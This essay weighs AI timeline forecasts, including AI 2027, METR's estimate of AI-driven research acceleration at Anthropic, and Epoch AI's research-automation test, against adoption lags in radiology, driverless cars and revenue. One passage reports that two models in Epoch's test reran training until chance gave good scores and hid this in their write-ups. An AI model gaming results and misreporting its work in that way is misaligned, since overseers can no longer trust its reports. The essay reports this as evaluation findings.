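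The square root is an assumption, and other formulas give much smaller effects. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, doing the other half ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 under the square-root formula. Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly notes that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can help only up to a limit.

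### AI 2027 and its successor

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027, the automated coders speed up research, and AI reaches superintelligence within about a year. In the forecast behind the scenario, AI research runs about five times as fast once a superhuman coder exists, and about 25 times as fast once AI surpasses the best human researchers.

The dates for the coder came partly from extending the trend in METR's time horizons. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticised this curve because it reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, any number of doublings will fit into 50 months.

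As a result, the forecast date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on the starting point. On that curve, an AI system with a 15-minute horizon reaches a horizon of one working month in about 31 months. A system with a 15-second horizon, which is 60 times shorter, takes 40 months, or nine months longer. If the horizon instead doubled steadily every five months, the gap would be about 30 months.

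Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the idea of acceleration. He and his co-authors argue that an AI able to do any task a person can do has no maximum task length, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than a steady doubling. This is a fair argument for some acceleration eventually, but it does not show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right figure.

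titotal also found that a curve in a published graph did not come from the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge the error, which affects how the forecast looks in hindsight. Time horizons have grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph. A reader who saw only the graph would think that the forecast had been much too fast, while the model behind it was almost exactly right on this measure.

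The AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with its AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. A forecaster enters the present time horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon an AI system would need to automate coding. Other inputs include how much AI already helps with coding and how quickly computing power and staff are growing. The model also includes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste lets a laboratory learn more from the same number of chips, which partly offsets the limit on experiments.

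The model gives dates for several milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is stricter: a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, which the model's developers now call AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

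### How the dates moved

The authors' forecasts for these milestones have moved both later and earlier:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
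| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | – |

The first five rows give medians or even odds, but they do not form a single series because the milestones differ in difficulty. But Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in April their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. By November, the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher was earlier than April's date for an automated coder, an easier milestone, so the change was larger than it appears in the table.

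The April revision came mostly from faster growth in time horizons, and partly from the rapid rise in AI companies' revenue and from researchers at those companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. Counting such predictions makes sense because if nobody inside the companies expected an early date, that would be good evidence against one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

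OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but other quantities lagged behind the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up AI research by less than predicted. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of this effect for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was only about as high as their original one for the beginning of the scenario.

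In February 2026, the feedback loop looked weaker than AI 2027 had predicted. By November, the AI 2027 team thought the loop was five months ahead of the scenario, mainly because of a study of one company.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

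METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Either the index had scored Anthropic's older models too low, in which case some of the speed-up isn't real, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising.

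*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the historical rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. The same arithmetic gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end.

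METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the missing pages might not settle the question. The redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for predicting further acceleration. METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent such acceleration over the coming year.

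Staff reports are one possible check. Anthropic employees informally say they work about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models, which is close to the tenfold gain Cotra calculated. However, METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI supplements such judgements by tracking experiments, code changes and its models' scores on a capabilities index.

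Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In a securities filing in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

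### How surprising the estimate was

Most forecasters had not expected AI to help this much so soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's from August 2026, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. That probability applies only to the acceleration caused by AI, not to METR's overall estimate that progress is twice as fast as before.

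*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who publishes AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier an Anthropic document about its Opus 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.5 or more. But METR's range is wide enough that Greenblatt may still have been right. If the true overall pace is 1.3 times the old one and 80% of the gain comes from AI, the speed-up from AI is 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's forecast.

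In an earlier survey, from August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a larger acceleration. The question was how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured by effective compute, which counts both extra computing power and algorithms that do more with the same amount. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outdo people at month-long research projects, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. The groups were very small, but the answers suggest that the forecasters did not take a threefold acceleration for granted even when they assumed AI was very capable at research.

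After METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of dating a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
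| Use only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most use figures from Anthropic or its staff, and an error in METR's estimate would affect several of them. The forecasters combined the methods' results with their own judgement and predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

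The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the least trust. It comes from running an existing model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI produced the speed-up that METR's estimate implied. Those runs came from the fastest 4% of the model's runs, and the model had already failed to predict the speed-up. In the typical run that was kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May led to later dates.

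### Tests of AI's own research

Epoch AI tested something close to research taste in October, and the models did poorly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Epoch asked AI systems to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The human researchers' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to think of the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

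GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. Epoch AI lowered that figure to 15% because Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods, so neither model invented anything useful.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory that has to check every result by hand loses some of the time that AI saves, which weakens the feedback loop.

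Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, which made the task much easier, but they still didn't match the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having research ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

These results conflict with METR's estimate less than they seem to. AI can speed up research by writing code, preparing data and tuning existing methods while people still choose what to investigate, and Owen and Bye agree that it already does such work. Epoch AI's test also covered only one method and used public models, while Anthropic's researchers use stronger internal ones. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do well at the kind of task in that test. AI may need quite different abilities to replace researchers,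 even if it has doubled the pace of progress by helping them.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes the same gap more broadly, as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's ability to improve itself use checkable tasks, and METR's estimate also concerns well-specified work. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the complete research papers that AI agents wrote for a project by these researchers.

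They argue more broadly that people and institutions will determine how fast society changes. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to run them. This is a reason to expect the effects of a superhuman AI researcher to arrive later. Slow institutions may not delay its development much, however, because most AI research takes place inside a few companies that are already reorganising around AI.

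Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improvement seriously. Their views are therefore closer to those in AI 2027 than the public argument suggests, as the two camps' joint statement of November 2025 also showed. The camps' main disagreement about self-improvement is whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended research. Repeated tests of the kind Epoch AI ran can help settle it.

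### Good updating or a loose model

Forecasters who change their dates often aren't necessarily bad at forecasting. A forecaster who expects to choose a later date soon should move to it now, so good revisions look unpredictable. The AI 2027 forecasts moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, which doesn't fit the familiar pattern of postponing a deadline each time it comes near.

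Large revisions can also be reasonable after a surprise. Suppose someone had given a 90% chance to Kokotajlo's August model, under which a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had a 4% chance, and a 10% chance to a faster model, under which it had a 50% chance. If the speed-up then happened, the probability of the faster model would rise from 10% to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 58%. This assumes the speed-up was real, and METR's range leaves considerable doubt about that.

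Forecasters who overreact, giving too much weight to the latest few months, tend to move one way and then back again. Lifland's median for strong AGI went from 2031 to 2035 in seven months, and his forecasts for other milestones have since moved much earlier. This fits overreaction, but it also fits a real change in the pace of progress, and three or four revisions are too few to tell which it was.

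The August model was specific enough to be tested, and it gave a low probability to something that METR then reported. Lifland and colleagues came to no firm conclusion about why it failed, and they kept using it after filtering out some of its runs. Without knowing which part of the model was wrong, they can't be confident that the remaining runs are right about 2027.

Forecasts from the same model still depend heavily on judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and measurements, but their median dates for an automated coder were two years apart because they made different assumptions and judged the model's results differently. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test such models, vary their inputs and compare their forecasts with events, as researchers do with climate models. An unpaid outsider, titotal, showed the value of such testing by finding problems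 in a forecast that many people had already read.

New measurements could narrow the dates more than better equations would. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability, followed by no further change in pace, although the internal models count against this. If AI's contribution stays at 1.7, Anthropic has had a one-time gain. If it rose from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November, as assumed in one version of the calculation, and keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 2.4 by May 2027 and 3.4 by November 2027. METR's main estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so repeating the study in May 2027 with the same precision might not distinguish a one-time gain from a loop that is getting stronger.

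## Why ability in a test does not date use in the world

Even if we correctly forecast what AI will be able to do, we still don't know when people will use it. Before a system that passes a test can do ordinary work, someone has to handle its rare failures, take responsibility for them, get permission where the law requires it, and change how people work. In radiology and driverless cars, these steps took much longer than prominent forecasters expected. But AI companies' sales have grown much faster than forecast, so adding ten years to every forecast date would be a mistake.

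### How small error rates add up

Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it completes the job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes 36% of jobs.

| Success per step | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost never |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

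A system that gets 95% of single steps right fails almost two-thirds of 20-step jobs, while one that gets 99% right fails fewer than one in five, even though their scores on a benchmark of single steps look nearly the same. To complete 99% of these jobs, a system would need to get 99.95% of steps right, which is one error in 2,000 steps.

Real systems can do better than the table suggests because they sometimes correct their own mistakes. A system that makes an error in 5% of steps but repairs half of those errors completes 60% of the 20-step jobs instead of 36%. METR's time horizons already account for such repairs, since METR scores whole tasks. But METR publishes these horizons for 50% and 80% success, and few employers would let someone who fails one task in five work unsupervised.

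The value of an unreliable system depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Say a job takes a person an hour and AI gets it right 82% of the time. If checking takes 15 minutes and the person has to redo each failure from scratch, they spend an average of 15 + 0.18 × 60 = 26 minutes per job, which saves more than half the time. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 61 minutes, slightly longer than doing the job without AI.

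Programmers can often check code by running automatic tests, while a radiologist more or less has to read a scan to check an AI system's reading of it. This difference helps explain why AI spread so early in software. Even there, the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong for the industry.

### Who answers for a mistake

A few medical systems work without a doctor checking each result. One of them, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* lists the conditions on its use. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and the software needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils a photograph, the software has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

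The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a much lower standard for software that assists a doctor than for software that works alone. The maker of assistive software only has to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. Software that works alone must also reliably reject any image it can't handle, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A company that retrains its model needs a new approval, so hospitals tend to use models well behind the best available.

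Approval does not settle who pays for a missed diagnosis. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR addresses this by promising to pay for damage caused by the software's errors if the clinic followed the rules.

Much of the work social media companies do faces none of these obstacles. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. A wrongly deleted post matters to its author, but the company can restore it, and no licensed professional has to approve the deletion.

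### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton* also records his qualification, which many retellings omit, that it might take ten years. That put the two deadlines at November 2021 and November 2026.

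The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other leading AI researchers on the stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object, and that the argument seemed compelling at the time. Deep learning had just become very good at recognising images, and radiologists' work involves interpreting them.

AI soon matched or beat radiologists on some tests. CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The FDA has since cleared more than 700 radiology models. According to Mousa, these models do well on common conditions such as pneumonia and certain tumours, but most look for a single finding in one type of image. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that US radiologists read.

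More general systems are now appearing. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reported in September that the journal *Science* had published a general medical-imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Broader models could replace dozens of separate programs, but hospitals would still have to test how well they work on their own patients.

A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when it reads scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers often leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training data. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

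An earlier generation of software did well in tests but much worse in practice. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, X-rays that screen for breast cancer, in 1998. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of US mammograms, partly because Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, paid extra for it. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002, the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

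The software seems to have changed how doctors read the images. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group apparently assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer. A test of the software alone would not have shown this effect.

The number of radiologists has grown since Hinton's remark. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than ten years ago and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa gives a lower average of $520,000, up 48% from 2015. In 2025 US training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the number of radiologists grew by 55%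 to 400 between 2016 and 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hospitals also lack technologists to operate the scanners. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, put the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI halved the reading time, each case would take 18% less time, and the same staff could handle about 22% more cases. US caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, enough to use up all the time saved.

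The 36% figure is old and comes from hospital staff. As a reader of Mousa objected, many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, so AI could replace much more of their work. The law protects them for now, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article from a company that sells software to radiologists, disputes this. Both sides have a financial interest, because Katz's hospitals would save on salaries and the company would lose customers. If Katz is right, AI's ability is closer to what Hinton predicted than the employment figures suggest, and rules account for more of the delay.

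Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he considered himself wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to read most images together.

Even on the narrower reading, the five-year date was wrong. The ten-year date is harder to judge, because AI detects some findings better than radiologists do in tests, but nobody has shown that it does so across all the images they read. His advice was worse than his forecast, because a doctor who began five or six years of specialist training in 2016 has been earning a high salary for several years, and would have gained from ignoring him even if AI takes over the work in the 2030s.

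### Driverless cars

Car makers gave dates for their own products, over which they had more control than Hinton had over hospitals. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) described a planned ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals. Fortune (2017) reported that General Motors aimed to run driverless cars at scale in dense cities in 2019. In April 2019, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure" (Inverse, *Tesla Autonomy Day*).

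| Company | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless ride-hailing at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

In July 2019, General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, gave up its plan to launch a commercial service that year because the cars needed more testing (White, 2019, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*). Cruise later became the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. Then one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024.

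Brooks (2026), whose *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* is the source of that history, also points out that the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed. The term once meant a family car that could go anywhere without a driver, but now means a taxi service in certain cities, with staff who help the cars remotely and workers who go out to close doors that passengers left open. People who say the old forecasts have finally come true are usually judging them by this easier version.

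The leading service is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. In November 2026 it was providing more than half a million passenger trips a week in 15 US metropolitan areas. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimates from that month's safety recalls that Waymo's fleet had 4,488 vehicles. This is less than 0.5% of the million cars Musk had promised for 2020.

Waymo's cars in California still need human help, according to regulators' data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides. The cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, which adds to the cost of each trip.

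Four requests per 100 rides is manageable if they are spread out, but failures are often related. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but it sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. A success rate averaged over ordinary days would not have revealed this problem.

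Construction zones caused a longer delay. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into roadworks, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California then barred Waymo from its motorways. Waymo also paused motorway rides in every other market, although the recent roadworks incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

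Waymo has also fallen behind its own forecast. Waymo (2025) said in December that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its weekly total doubled from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, but it has announced no higher round number since. FutureSearch thinks Waymo is highly unlikely to reach a million on time and expects it to report about 650,000 early next year.

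LEAP's forecasts for these services depend mainly on the assumed growth rate. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who works on LEAP, assumed it would double each year and got 2.2%. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI's abilities are like a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with cities and regulations one at a time. Waymo's growth so far is closer to doubling than to tripling.

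### Whether better AI would spread faster

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor make a general argument from cases like these. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from their use, and expect use to set the pace of social change. In slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI will transform society "over decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument partly on about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most of the organisations still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to test in every situation where they will be used. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety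 therefore limits how quickly AI can be adopted in high-stakes work. Driverless cars improve by collecting data on the road, but their makers can expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last, so the process has taken more than two decades.

They also distinguish between how many people use a technology and how much those people use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Personal computers took longer to reach half as many people, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot.

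The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues in reply that this evidence describes the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital has to buy and install a sepsis tool and train its doctors to use it, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can use a general AI system without first redesigning their work, because it can take instructions much as an assistant does.

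The AI Futures Project also argues that a few early users matter more than the average user. If AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt the best systems quickly, slow adoption by hospitals makes little difference to its scenario. AI companies face few regulations on internal use, and sufficiently capable AI could then help overcome the obstacles elsewhere.

A teenager learns to drive in a few months, while driverless cars have taken far longer to develop. The AI Futures Project concludes that this reflects how much data current AI needs to learn, which could change. That explains the slow learning well, but the cars also need evidence that they are safe. A state can license a teenager after a short test because people have a century's experience of how human drivers behave, which they lack for a new AI driver.

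Collecting evidence takes a long time when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a car causes fewer than one fatal crash in 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's fleet, at its recent pace of six million miles a week, would cover that distance in a year. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving as much as a Waymo car, would need more than 40 years. Better simulations could shorten this, but only if they include the unusual situations that cause the crashes.

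The two sides are partly describing different kinds of use. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan has an obvious flaw still makes the decision and is responsible for the result, so this use needs no approval or new insurance policy. The doctor's hospital may wait many years before it lets AI treat a patient alone. The adoption figures in the reply are good evidence that consulting AI spreads quickly, but weak evidence about how soon AI will be used without supervision. The argument about AI companies' internal use is harder to dismiss.

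### Sales that beat the forecasts

AI companies' revenue surprised people who expected rapid progress by growing faster than they predicted, so use does not always lag behind forecasts. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, end of 2025 (AI Digest respondents) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
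| OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Epoch AI looked for an explanation of the first miss. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI portion dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. A few respondents may have forecast total sales for 2025 instead of the annualised rate, though the written reasons suggest that most did not.

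The last two rows come from Todd, who also found that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Todd expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, but now thinks that may have been too optimistic.

Revenue can grow this fast because AI is easy to buy. A manager can give a thousand employees access in an afternoon, long before anyone works out which tasks to hand over or how to check the results. People can also pay for AI themselves. Sales therefore reflect not only what customers have already gained from AI, but also what they expect to gain and what they are willing to spend to find out whether it helps.

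### Why the economy has hardly changed

AI sales can grow quickly with little effect on overall output and employment, mainly because the economy is so large. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so $100 billion in revenue would be about a third of one percent of that, even if every customer were American. Some of that revenue also replaces spending on other software or services, so it adds nothing to the total.

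Customers may gain much more than they pay, but the gain is still hard to see in national figures. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. At both ends of that range, the assisted hours became about 25% more productive. If the same gain applied to 5.7% of work, productivity would be about 1.4% higher than without AI. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary changes in growth can easily hide.

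Employment can change even less than productivity. Radiologists used faster tools to read more scans, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that spreadsheets similarly moved accountants into advisory work. A stable national job total fits economists' modest forecasts of growth and jobs, but some people could still have lost work to AI, because some jobs may shrink while others grow.

If sales kept tripling every year, the $100 billion of July 2026 would become $2.7 trillion by July 2029, about 9% of what the United States now produces in a year. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for tools that made no measurable difference to their output or costs, so either sales growth will slow sharply or AI will begin to show up in the national statistics.

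## What caution about AI dates does and does not justify

Forecasters have misjudged AI dates so often that many people conclude advanced AI must be a long way off. Muehlhauser studied old forecasts partly to test the argument that AI has a history of hype, so today's dates are probably too early as well.

The argument works only if forecasts keep erring in the same direction, and most forecasts scored since 2021 gave dates that were too late. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, many readers accused the article of repeating company leaders' hype. In October 2026 Todd checked the article's figures for the end of 2026 and found about three on track and three or four too low. Lowering those figures to allow for hype would have made them less accurate.

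Some allowance for bias is still reasonable. AI Impacts estimates that median dates from groups that attract optimists, such as people who choose to work on AGI, are around two decades too early. Applying the same correction to superforecasters would make little sense, because they have mostly underestimated AI.

### Why uncertain does not mean distant

A poor forecasting record is mainly a reason to give a wider range of dates, which puts more probability on early dates as well as late ones.

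A lognormal distribution, a common way to describe a wait of unknown length, shows how large the effect is. It treats errors as multiples, so the wait is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The chance that the event happens within t years is:

Φ(ln(t ÷ median) ÷ s)

Here s is the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Suppose a forecaster has a median of six years. The actual wait has about a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of 1.5 of that median if the spread is 0.4, or within a factor of 2.7 if the spread is 1.0.

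| Forecast | Within 2 years | Between 4 and 9 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 6 years, spread 0.4 | 0.3% | 69% | 1% |
| Median 6 years, spread 1.0 | 14% | 31% | 18% |
| Median 12 years, spread 1.0 | 4% | 25% | 41% |

From the first row to the second, the forecaster keeps the same median but becomes less sure of it. The chance of a wait longer than 15 years rises from 1% to 18%, and the chance of arrival within two years rises from 0.3% to 14%. In the last row, the forecaster also decides that people tend to give dates that are too early, and doubles the median. Even then, arrival within two years is about 12 times as likely as in the first row.

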